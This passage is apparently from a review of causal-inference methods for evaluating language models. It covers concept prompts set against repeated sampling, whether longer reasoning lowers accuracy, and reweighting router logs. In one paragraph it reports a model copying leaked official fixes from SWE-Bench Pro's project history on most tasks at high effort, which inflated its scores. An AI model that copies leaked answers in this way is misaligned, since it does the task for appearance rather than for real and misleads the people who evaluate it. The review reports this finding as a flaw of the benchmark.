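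A model's score can rise a lot without hints if a question counts as solved when any of several attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, on 821 questions from Omni-MATH-Rule. The model scored 10.2% with one attempt per question and 69.1% with 256. Okita used a different model, different questions and a different number of attempts, so this is not a direct test of CIKA. But it shows that many attempts and an answer key can be enough to score near 70% on this benchmark.

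Repeated attempts would also produce the pattern of CIKA's gains. Its later stages added 53.9 points on the easiest questions and 12.2 on the hardest. (These gains are over a baseline of about 26%, lower than the 35.8% reported elsewhere for the same benchmark.) Okita suggests that the prompt is a less accurate substitute for real mastery on harder questions, so δ is larger. But additional attempts of any kind would also help less on questions the model almost never gets right.

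### Removing one component at a time

Okita tried to isolate what each part of CIKA contributes by removing one part at a time and testing the rest on 100 randomly chosen questions from Omni-MATH-Rule. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 34% without the causal estimates, 36% without the control for confounding, and 42% without the 12 general strategies. Accuracy was 31.6% with only retrieved examples and no intervention.

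Three of the reported figures, 69.7%, 35.8% (for the initial vote) and 31.6%, cannot be shares of 100 questions because they are not whole percentages. They could be averages over repeated runs. Okita says only that the full system's accuracy on the sample coincides with its accuracy on the whole benchmark. If the figures for the full system and the initial vote come from all 2,821 questions, the full and reduced systems were tested on different sets of questions. With random sampling, the resulting error would usually be within about 5 points, so it could not explain drops of 20 to 36 points.

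The number of attempts is a more serious problem. The probe uses ten attempts per concept, and the general strategies add up to 12 more. Removing a component can therefore remove chances to find the right answer as well as causal information. The drops from removing five components one at a time total 144.5 points, but the whole system gained only 33.9 points over the initial vote, so the drops can't be read as separate contributions.

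The result for confounding is especially hard to interpret. Okita describes the missing component as the "difference adjustment", which seems to mean subtracting the model's base accuracy from its accuracy with the prompt. But on a given question, CIKA subtracts the same number for every concept, so the subtraction leaves their order unchanged and could affect the search only by changing which concepts pass the significance threshold. It is unclear why omitting the subtraction would cause a 33.7-point drop, and the drop is not evidence that CIKA had removed a bias due to difficulty.

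### Comparing methods with equal numbers of attempts

The obvious alternative to CIKA is to ask the same model the same question 110 times without hints and count the question as solved if any answer is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Okita calculates the chance of at least one success as 1 − (1 − p)¹¹⁰, which is 10.4% for p = 0.001, 42.4% for p = 0.005, 66.9% for p = 0.01 and 99.6% for p = 0.05. The actual success rate depends on how p varies among the questions that the initial vote got wrong. Okita did not measure that variation, and lists a comparison using equal numbers of calls as one of the next steps.

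We can also use the formula to find how low p would have to be for CIKA to have an advantage. CIKA's later stages solved 955 of the 1,810 questions on which the vote failed, or 53%. If those questions were all equally difficult, unaided repetition would match this at p = 0.0068, or about seven correct answers in a thousand attempts. Real questions vary in difficulty, which reduces the number that repetition solves for a given average p, so the average would have to be higher. Still, a vote can fail even when p is much larger. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time will usually lose a vote over eight attempts, but it is practically certain to be right at least once in 110.

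Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, ran this kind of comparison on a similar earlier system, in which one model suggests concepts and another uses them to answer. They allowed 100 attempts per question, both with and without the concepts, on MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH. The earlier work had limited how much the answers could vary in the unaided condition. When the researchers relaxed this limit in both conditions, the concepts lowered the success rate in 24 of 25 combinations of models, by up to 2.2 points.

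The concepts did help on harder questions. Labiad and colleagues selected 1,000 questions that a 32-billion-parameter model had failed to answer correctly in 128 attempts, and trained a smaller model to suggest concepts for them. With another 128 attempts, the larger model solved 39.2% of the questions with these suggestions and 19.0% without them. It solved 22.6% with generic advice, such as breaking the problem into parts, and 23.9% with concepts suggested for a different question. About 15 of the 20 points gained depended on matching the concept to the question. Only 0.44% of the suggested concepts appeared to contain the answer.

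This is better evidence for concept prompts than Okita's test provides, because every condition used the same questions and allowed the same number of attempts. It also weakens the inference Okita draws from the 955 additional solutions. The larger model had failed each of the 1,000 questions 128 times, yet it solved 19% of them when it simply tried again. A question that a model gets wrong in a vote over eight attempts is much less likely to be beyond its unaided ability than one it has failed 128 times.

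The concepts may also have helped for a different reason than Okita's. Labiad and colleagues kept the number of attempts at 128 and varied how many concepts those attempts were spread over. The model solved 22.7% of the questions with one concept and 39.8% with ten, while the chance that any single attempt succeeded hardly changed. Most of that gain came from trying different approaches, which a system could do without identifying a particular concept that the model knew but had failed to use.

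## Whether longer reasoning makes answers worse

In Okita's experiment, the experimenter chose the prompt, but when the treatment is reasoning length, the model usually determines it by how much it happens to write before answering. In data of this kind, long reasoning looks harmful. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the 500 MATH-500 questions into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and falls to 44.4% in the longest.

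The groups contain different questions, however. Hard questions tend to draw both longer chains and more wrong answers, so difficulty confounds the comparison.

### Comparing answers to the same question

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. They collected 16 answers per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 questions from HARP, a collection of US mathematics competition questions, and the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond. As in Okita's probe, difficulty is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can't bias the comparison.

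To use only the differences among answers to the same question, they subtracted each question's average from the figures for its answers. Statisticians call this method fixed effects. An invented example with four questions and four answers to each shows how it works:

| Question | Length (thousand words) | Correct | Length minus question average | Correctness minus question average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
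| A | 1, 2, 2, 3 | yes, yes, yes, yes | −1, 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | yes, yes, no, yes | −3, −1, +1, +3 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 |
| C | 5, 7, 9, 11 | no, yes, no, no | −3, −1, +1, +3 | −0.25, +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 |
| D | 10, 11, 11, 12 | no, no, no, no | −1, 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Across all 16 answers, the correlation between length and correctness is −0.77, and accuracy falls by about 10 points for each additional thousand words. Most of this pattern comes from differences between the questions, since the model gives short, correct answers to question A and long, incorrect answers to question D.

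The last two columns remove those differences. For each answer, we multiply the two deviations, and then we add up the products. Question B gives

(−3 × 0.25) + (−1 × 0.25) + (1 × −0.75) + (3 × 0.25) = −1

Question C also gives −1. Questions A and D give zero because correctness never varies, and Feng and colleagues leave such questions out. In B and C, the squared deviations of length add up to 40 and those of correctness to 1.5, so

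correlation within questions = −2 / √(40 × 1.5) = −0.26

The slope is −2/40, a loss of 5 points of accuracy per thousand words, which is half the raw figure. The other half was due to difficulty. The subtraction removes everything that stays the same across the answers to a question, including its difficulty, subject and wording, so no one had to measure difficulty.

### What remains after the subtraction

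Feng and colleagues applied this method to a chain's length in characters, its review ratio and its failed-step fraction. The review ratio is the share of the text that checks, restates or undoes earlier steps without making progress. Another language model labelled this text, and its labels agreed with human labels 90% of the time. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked after turning each chain into a diagram of steps.

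Shorter chains were still more accurate for most models on both sets of questions. Lower review ratios also went with higher accuracy for most models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent of the three measures, and its correlation with accuracy was negative and significant for all ten models on both sets. Feng and colleagues suggest that failed steps explain the other two results, because an abandoned attempt adds both length and backtracking.

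The correlations were most consistent at the three hardest of HARP's six levels. On easier questions the results were mixed, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer chains.

### Random intercepts

As a second test, Feng and colleagues fitted a model with random intercepts:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × metric + u(question)

The term u adjusts for how easy each question is. This resembles subtracting question averages, but the model treats the adjustments as random draws from a normal distribution, unrelated to the metric. When the metric is length, this means assuming that harder questions don't lead to longer reasoning chains, even though the adjustment was needed because they do.

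When the assumption fails, the estimate mixes the comparison within questions with the biased comparison between them. In the invented example, an extreme case, average length tracks average accuracy so closely that no differences between questions remain for a linear random-intercept model to adjust for. Its slope therefore equals the raw slope of about 10 points per thousand words. Collecting more answers per question, such as 16 instead of four, reduces the bias. Adding each question's average length to the model as a separate variable would largely remove it.

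Feng and colleagues report that the two methods largely agree. Where the fixed-effects correlation is significant, the random-intercept coefficient is also significant and has the same sign. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of statistical model. It is weaker evidence against confounding, because the random-intercept model is more vulnerable to it and neither method can adjust for anything that varies among answers to the same question.

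### Questions that the model always or never solves

Questions A and D contributed nothing to the within-question estimate because correctness does not vary on such questions, even if length varies a lot. Questions that a model almost always or almost never solves contribute little. If a model solves a question in 8 of 16 attempts, the squared deviations of correctness add up to 4, compared with 0.94 if it solves the question once. The result therefore mainly describes questions that a model solves some of the time.

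This can exclude most of a benchmark. At HARP's easiest level, fewer than 100 of 800 answers remained, too few for Feng and colleagues to report a correlation. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for a different set of models. With 64 attempts at each of the 500 questions in MATH500, Qwen3-8B solved 357 every time and 21 never, so a fixed-effects estimate would use only the other 122. On GSM8K, it would use 148 of 1,319. The questions that a model solves only some of the time also differ between models, so if length matters more for one model than for another, that may be because the estimates use different questions.

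He and colleagues also grouped questions by difficulty, based on how often the model solved them, using three sizes of Qwen3. They measured each answer's length relative to the correct answers to the same question. For questions solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, accuracy was highest around the average length of a correct answer, or slightly below it, and lower for shorter and longer answers. For easier and harder questions, accuracy hardly changed with length, partly because accuracy has little room to vary in a group defined by accuracy above 75%. The peak in the middle group is more informative because it suggests that very short chains are also less accurate, which a single correlation coefficient can't show.

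Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, found a similar rise and fall in accuracy. They sampled ten answers per question from two small models and ranked them by length. Depending on the model and benchmark, the most accurate answers were the shortest, the second shortest or the fourth shortest. But the researchers stopped every answer at about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An answer cut off at that limit is long and almost certain to be wrong. On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so the limit probably accounts for part of the decline among the longest answers.

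### Wrong turns

Comparing answers to the same question doesn't control for differences between attempts. Suppose a model starts well in half of its attempts at a question and takes a wrong turn early in the other half. After a good start, it writes 4,000 words and is right 80% of the time. After a wrong turn, it writes 8,000 words and is right 40% of the time. The long answers are 40 percentage points less accurate than the short ones, even if length has no effect on accuracy. The wrong turn causes both the extra length and the extra errors, and subtracting the question's average doesn't remove its effect.

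There is good evidence that this happens. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, sampled 128 answers per question and found, as Feng and colleagues did, that longer answers to the same question were less accurate. They read chains of different lengths and saw that the long ones had typically gone wrong early, for example by choosing an unsuitable method. They then cut wrong chains short and let the model continue from what was left. For most of these chains, continuing from just the first 20% of the text was much less likely to succeed than starting afresh.

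Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, located the errors step by step in a small DeepSeek model's solutions to competition questions. Over 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the chain, and most of the extra length of wrong chains came afterwards. When the model resumed from the last valid step, it reached the right answer at least once in more than 20% of the failed cases. In those cases the model could solve the question, and the original chain was long largely because of the mistake.

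One way to adjust for wrong turns is to compare only answers that take the same approach. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) sampled many answers to each question and paired short ones with answers at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, reading both answers with the numbers hidden. In the unpaired data, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 for Qwen3-4B. Among the pairs, the longer answer was only 0.5 points less accurate on average (95% interval 0.0 to 1.0) across 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH-500. With a second judge model from a different developer, the difference was 0.7 points. For models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, which were trained on R1's reasoning, the longer answer was 1.9 points more accurate.

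This is the strongest evidence that the negative correlation within questions mostly reflects the kind of attempt the model makes. But the pairing could hide some harm. If a long chain gives the model more opportunities to abandon a good plan for a bad one, the change of plan is an effect of length, and comparing only answers with the same plan excludes it, which would be overcontrol bias. Wang and Reid's result rules out a sizeable effect of wordiness, but not an effect of continuing to look for alternatives.

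Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, may also have affected both length and accuracy in the main study. Feng and colleagues used four temperatures for each question and pooled the answers. If a higher temperature makes chains longer and less accurate, it is another common cause of length and accuracy within each question. Subtracting a separate average for each combination of question and temperature would remove this bias. Temperature can't explain the failed-step correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was still significant on both sets of questions even though the model ran at a single temperature.

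### Choosing the shortest of 64 answers

Because correlations don't establish causation, Feng and colleagues ran two further experiments. In the first, they generated 64 answers to each question, ranked them by one of the three metrics, and kept the top answer. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, keeping the answer with the lowest failed-step fraction was roughly 5 to 13 points more accurate than keeping a random one. Choosing by length or review ratio also helped most models, although choosing the shortest answer did not help GPT-oss 120B. Feng and colleagues describe these gains as causal evidence for all three metrics.

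The experiment changes the rule for choosing an answer and shows that the new rule works, but it doesn't change the length of any chain. In the example above, half of the attempts have 4,000 words and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 8,000 words and are right 40% of the time. Choosing the shortest of 64 attempts instead of a random one raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, even though shortening a chain would have no effect on accuracy. Selecting answers by any good predictor of correctness would also raise accuracy, whether or not the predictor is a cause of correctness.

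When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 180 HARP questions, choosing the shortest answer reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. They suspect that these questions were in Qwen's training data, which could change how an answer's length relates to its quality. Whatever the reason, if shorter reasoning directly improved answers, the effect would be unlikely to reverse so completely on another set of mathematics questions.

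### Deleting a failed branch

The second experiment changes the reasoning itself. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong chains from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B and found the first and last abandoned attempts in each. They cut the chain off after the abandoned attempt and let the model continue eight times with the attempt left in, eight times with it deleted, and eight times with it replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

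| | Failed branch kept | Deleted | Replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and for these chains the failed branch lowered the chance of success by 8 to 14 points. In three of the four comparisons, replacing the branch with a summary, which still records what the model tried, gave most of the benefit of deleting it. The harm in those three therefore came mostly from the full text of the attempt and much less from the information that it had failed. But for GPT-oss 120B at the first failed branch, the summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points gained by deletion.

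The main limitation is that all 240 chains had ended in a wrong answer, which makes their failed branches more likely to be harmful ones. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time without an abandoned attempt, and that half of such attempts are helpful and raise this to 60%, while the other half are misleading and lower it to 20%. Abandoned attempts then have no effect on average, but two thirds of the chains that end in a wrong answer contain a misleading one. If the model continues from these wrong-answer chains, it will succeed 33% of the time with the attempt left in and 40% with it deleted. Deletion appears to help by 7 points, close to the gain at R1's first failed branch. The 14-point gain at the last one would require larger differences between helpful and misleading attempts. Repeating the experiment on chains that ended correctly would show how much of the effect is due to this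 selection.

Feng and colleagues also didn't test deleting a similar amount of text from elsewhere in the chain for comparison. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that a model does worse the more of a wrong chain it has to continue from, so removing almost any late part of such a chain might help. Finally, the experiment doesn't measure the effect of length, because it didn't limit how much the model could write after the cut. It supports the narrower conclusion that a model has difficulty ignoring its own failed attempts.

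### Cutting reasoning short

To measure the effect of reasoning length, an experimenter has to set the length. The usual technique is budget forcing, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes. If the reasoning reaches a chosen limit, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer. If the model would end its reasoning too early, the experimenter suppresses the marker and adds "Wait".

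Letting a model reason for longer generally helps, at least up to a point. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 60 AIME questions with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at the smallest budget to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On MATH-500, which rates its questions by difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest questions and 7,500 for the hardest.

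Zhou and colleagues interpret the final drop of 0.9 points as overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct answer after further reasoning. But that drop is about half of one question out of 60. They ran the model without randomness, so its accuracy should change in steps of at least one question, or 1.7 points, and it is unclear how they arrived at such figures. As support, they show that accuracy falls by about the same amount when the model writes long chains without being forced to. But that comparison mixes answers to different questions, so difficulty alone could produce the decline. Their experiment is convincing about the large gain from the first several thousand tokens, but much less convincing about harm at the end.

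A larger token budget can help even when longer chains of reasoning are less accurate. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on 1,276 hard questions, mostly from mathematics competitions and graduate-level exams. Among 387 pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the shorter answer was right 60% of the time. (On another set of questions the figure was 54%, which is compatible with no difference.) Yet when Lorup let the 213 chains that had hit a limit of 32,000 tokens continue to 80,000, the model solved 32 more questions. Both results can hold because the pairs compare attempts that differed from the start, while raising the limit lets an unfinished attempt continue and possibly reach the right answer.

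In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), Guan, Li and colleagues cut each chain about every 256 tokens to find where it should have ended, and had the model answer 16 times at each cut. Averaged over six models, the full chain was 9.03 points less accurate than the best stopping point. This design holds both the question and the attempt fixed, so neither difficulty nor an early wrong turn can confound the comparison. But the best point is the highest of many noisy estimates, so chance inflates its score, the same winner's curse that affected Okita's top-ranked concepts. An average chain of 8,281 tokens has about 33 possible stopping points. If the true chance of a correct answer were 50% at all of them, the best would still appear about 25 points better than the last. The overall bias is smaller because many chains are almost always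 right or almost always wrong wherever they stop, and chance inflates those much less. Still, the 9 points are an upper bound on the harm and could be mostly luck.

The stopping point may still matter for individual answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, ended chains at random points and found that answers switched between right and wrong more often than their model of sampling noise predicted. But these switches can go in either direction, so they don't show that continuing makes answers worse on average.

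### Making reasoning longer

Forcing a model to keep reasoning has had opposite effects on different models. *Continually self-improving AI* describes the technique for s1-32B, and forcing raised that model's accuracy. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that repeated forcing lengthened the average chain from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy steadily declined. The extra text often replaced useful partial work instead of extending it.

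These results are real effects of an intervention, but the intervention changes more than length. Inserting "Wait" just as the model is ready to answer also suggests that something may be wrong. If the model's answer was already correct, continuing can only leave it correct or make it wrong. Length is a poorly defined treatment here, since 8,000 tokens that a model writes because it has more to work out need not have the same effect as 8,000 tokens it writes because an experimenter keeps interrupting it.

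Commercial models offer a reasoning-effort setting, which is easier to use but isolates the effect of length even less well. Effort settings can also change the text of the prompt, so *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) bases its claims about the amount of reasoning on capped budgets instead. The settings may not change length much either. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found almost no difference in the length of reasoning about arithmetic between low and high effort.

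When higher effort does change accuracy, it can raise or lower it. On the same 200 questions about physical systems shown in images, *CaveBench* (2026) reports that high effort raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered another's from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models and found that they often solved more tasks overall at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. In repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would predict, so they aren't evidence that extra reasoning damaged those answers.

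Sun and colleagues also found that effort changes what a model does. In SWE-Bench Pro, one of their benchmarks, models have to fix faults in software, but the original version accidentally included the official fixes in the project's history. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at a very high setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the higher setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Comparing effort levels on the original version would have credited longer reasoning with answers that the model had copied.

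Setting reasoning length by hand doesn't separate its effect from problem difficulty if the experimenter chooses which attempts to lengthen or shorten based on their outcomes. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) raised the limit on reasoning steps for attempts that had failed and lowered it for attempts that had succeeded. As with CIKA's repeated attempts, some failed attempts will succeed when retried even at the original limit, so the effect of the extra steps is the recovery rate with them minus the recovery rate without them.

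Assigning the reasoning length in advance avoids this problem. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) instructed models either to answer directly or to reason at one of four lengths. On questions that had a definite answer, reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2 points. On questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, the models recognized this 77.1% of the time when answering directly and 62.1% of the time at the greatest length. On these questions, the instruction to reason longer did make answers worse, possibly because it encouraged the models to find an answer where there was none. Most benchmarks contain few questions of this kind.

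Training can also shorten a model's reasoning without interrupting it. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct answers. On 8,983 new questions with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the retrained model wrote about a third less, and its accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95% interval −0.8 to +0.4). If the length of ordinary chains were itself a major cause of errors, cutting a third of it should have noticeably improved accuracy. One reason it didn't is that, on the questions where Lorup checked, 86% of the reasoning tokens saved came from after the model had settled on its final answer. With the limit raised to 80,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard questions than the original (95% interval 1 to 49), and most of the loss was in competition mathematics.

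## Usage logs in which harder questions go to stronger models

Subtracting a question's average score works only if the question was answered several times, which is rare in usage logs. Many services use a router, a program that sends each user query to one of several models, often to save money by keeping the most expensive model for hard queries. The log then contains one model's answer to each query and some measure of its quality, but not how the other models would have done.

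Frauen and colleagues treat the query as the confounder, the choice of model as the treatment and the quality of the answer as the outcome. They point out that if a router sends harder queries to a larger model, average quality in the log can make the larger model look worse than the smaller one even when it isn't. The developer wants to know how well each model would do if it answered every query.

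Suppose a router handles 600 easy and 400 hard queries. It sends 540 easy and 40 hard queries to the small model and the rest to the large model.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy queries | 486 of 540 (90%) | 57 of 60 (95%) |
| Correct on hard queries | 16 of 40 (40%) | 216 of 360 (60%) |
| Raw score | 502 of 580 (86.6%) | 273 of 420 (65.0%) |
| Weighted score | 70% | 81% |

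The large model is better on both kinds of query, but its raw score is almost 22 points lower.

### Weighting each answer by its propensity

The small model's propensity, its chance of receiving a query, was 0.9 for easy queries and 0.1 for hard ones. Each hard query that it answered therefore has to stand for ten: itself and nine that went to the large model. Inverse propensity weighting divides each correct answer by the propensity of the model that gave it, adds up the results and divides by the number of queries in the log:

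small model = (486 / 0.9 + 16 / 0.1) / 1,000 = (540 + 160) / 1,000 = 0.70

large model = (57 / 0.1 + 216 / 0.9) / 1,000 = (570 + 240) / 1,000 = 0.81

With only two levels of difficulty, back-door adjustment would be just as easy. Weighting is more useful when the log contains thousands of different texts that nobody has sorted by difficulty. The analyst then needs only the probability that each query went to the model that answered it. A router can record that probability, or the analyst can estimate it from the text.

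### Combining weights with predictions

The doubly robust estimator also uses a prediction of how well the model would do on each query, based on the query's recorded features. It averages these predictions over the whole log and corrects them using the queries that the model did answer:

score = average over all queries of [prediction + (outcome − prediction) / propensity]

The second term is zero for queries that went to the other model. Suppose the analyst correctly predicts an accuracy of 0.90 for the small model on easy queries but wrongly predicts 0.60 on hard ones. The average prediction is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.78. The small model answered 40 hard queries and got 16 right, 8 fewer than predicted. Each of these queries has a weight of 10, so the correction lowers the total by 80 correct answers in 1,000 and brings the score back to 0.70.

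The table shows what happens if the analyst also gets the propensity for hard queries wrong.

| Small model's score | Correct propensity (0.1) | Wrong propensity (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Doubly robust, correct prediction (0.40) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Doubly robust, wrong prediction (0.60) | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Truong and Koyejo prove that it is enough for either the predictions or the propensities to be right. If the predictions are right, their errors average to zero, so the weights don't matter. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors measure how far off the predictions are on average, and the correction removes that amount.

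The predictions also reduce noise. A router with a propensity of 0.1 might by chance send the small model 46 hard queries instead of 40, and weighting each by 10 would then overcount hard queries. In this example, plain weighting with the router's stated propensities has a standard error of 4.1 points for the small model, compared with 3.2 for the doubly robust estimator with correct predictions. If the router used information about difficulty missing from the log and the analyst has to estimate the propensities, both the propensities and the predictions will be wrong, and neither method will help.

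### A test on simulated logs

Frauen and colleagues cite *Causal LLM Routing* by Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) as evidence that adjustment can substantially improve routing. The paper uses the doubly robust estimator to train new routers from logs. Its data came from two public collections, RouterBench, with 11 models, and SPROUT, with 13 models and 44,241 prompts. Both contain every model's answer to each prompt. The researchers simulated a log by keeping one answer per prompt, then compared routers trained on that log with a router trained on all the answers.

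The table gives the average answer quality, out of 100, when cost doesn't count. BERT and Llama are the language models that turned each prompt into numbers for the router.

| | No adjustment | Doubly robust, trained to choose well | Trained on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench, BERT | 66.5 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| RouterBench, Llama | 50.2 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| SPROUT, BERT | 66.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
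| SPROUT, Llama | 61.1 | 84.6 | 85.2 |

The adjusted routers did about as well as those trained on all the answers, but it's hard to credit this to removing confounding. On SPROUT with BERT, a method that predicted each model's performance from the prompt, without propensities, scored 83.3. Fitting the predictions to doubly robust estimates instead raised the score to 83.5, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the remaining gain came from training the router directly on the quality of its choices.

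The simulated log was also easier to work with than a real one. For each prompt, Tsiourvas and colleagues drew a model at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its accuracy on that prompt. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a model that was right was at most 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one that was wrong, and each of the 13 models had at least a 3% chance of being drawn on every prompt. A cost-saving router may almost never send hard queries to the small model.

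This rule also violates an assumption of the adjustment, because the draw depended on whether a model's answer was right. Correct answers were therefore overrepresented, even among prompts that looked identical to the analyst. A model that was right half the time on a certain kind of prompt could have a logged accuracy of around 70%, and weighting by propensities estimated from the prompt would not correct this. However, the distortion favors all the models in a similar way, so it mostly preserves their order, which is enough for routing. The experiment is good evidence that developers can train a router on one answer per prompt, but not that they can recover each model's true accuracy from a log.

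### The queries with a weight of 10

In the 1,000-query example, the 40 hard queries that went to the small model and the 60 easy ones that went to the large model each have a weight of 10. One more correct answer among the 40 would raise the small model's score by one point. The estimated difference between the models is 11 points, with a standard error of 3.8 and a 95% interval from about 4 to 18. The 100 queries with a weight of 10 are a tenth of the log but account for 88% of the variance.

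A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, which Truong and Koyejo define as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The small model answered 580 queries, but its effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,667, or about 214. The large model answered 420 queries, and its effective sample size is 155. If the router had assigned each query by a coin toss, about 390 queries would have measured the difference as precisely as these 1,000.

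Analysts often limit extreme weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias. Suppose we cap the weights at 5 and divide each model's weighted correct answers by its new total weight. The small model then scores 620 / 800, or 77.5%, and the large model 525 / 700, or 75%, so the worse model is ahead again.

Weights grow much faster when a system makes many decisions in a row. If an agent's run has 50 steps and the router had a 90% chance of making each of its choices, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The run therefore gets a weight of 194. *The Replay Gap* (2026) argues for this reason that weighting breaks down for agents that switch models partway through a task. It also found that runs diverged almost immediately after an early switch to a stronger model, so the old log contains little information about what the new model would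 have done afterward.

### A router that never deviates from its rule

Now suppose the router sends every easy query to the small model and every hard one to the large model. The small model answers 540 of its 600 queries correctly, and the large model answers 240 of its 400. The log has no results for the small model on hard queries or the large model on easy ones, so positivity fails. Without further assumptions, the large model's accuracy over all 1,000 queries could be anywhere from 70 points lower to 30 points higher than the small model's.

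Weighting may not reveal the problem. Every query in the log had a propensity of 1, so the calculation runs normally and gives the small model 540 / 1,000, or 54%, and the large model 24%. In effect, it counts every query that a model never received as a wrong answer. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that existing weighting methods can fail catastrophically on logs like this. They examine three remedies: considering only choices that the log covers, considering only new rules that stay close to the old one, and predicting the missing outcomes.

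The first two approaches don't estimate how the models compare on all queries. The third does, by extrapolation. For example, an analyst might assume that the large model is at least as accurate as the small one on every kind of query. The difference must then lie between 0 and 30 points, but this range is not evidence that the large model is better, because the analyst assumed it was. If the router sends queries to the large model when a difficulty score exceeds a cutoff, queries just above and just below the cutoff are about equally difficult. Comparing them gives the effect of using the large model for queries near the cutoff, but not for much easier or harder ones.

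Past changes to the routing rule can help too. Suppose the router sent no hard queries to the small model in January and 20% of them in February. If both months had the same number and mix of queries, the small model's propensity for hard queries was 10% over the whole period. *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an established method that pools logs in this way, weighting each answer by the average of the rules instead of the rule used at the time. The pooled comparison is valid only if the models and the standard for judging answers stayed the same.

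### What the log leaves out

Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for back-door adjustment. A router might also use the earlier conversation, the user's subscription or the server load. Server load is harmless if it doesn't affect answer quality or the kind of queries that arrive, and it even helps by making the choice of model less predictable. The user's subscription is more of a problem if paying customers tend to ask harder questions.

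As in the earlier example, the coarse label "hard" is also a problem if the router kept the hardest of these queries away from the small model. If that model would have answered only 25% of them correctly, its true score would be about 65% instead of 70%.

If an automated router chooses models partly at random and records the exact probability of each choice, the analyst can correct for the routing by weighting by those probabilities, without knowing what information produced them. Recording one number per query is much easier than recording everything the router took into account. This method doesn't work when users pick the model from a menu, because nobody knows the probability of their choices.

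Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study usage logs in which a common cause of treatment and outcome is missing from the text of the query. For example, a reader's taste for concise writing may lead them to choose a model known for it and also to rate its summaries more favorably.

Running the logged queries through the other models would supply the missing answers. This is enough if a program can check the answers, because the result is a crossed design. But *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that new answers are cheap to generate and expensive to grade by expert review or by their real effects. If the queries ask for summaries, for example, no user has rated the new ones, and the ratings in the log come from people who chose the model themselves.

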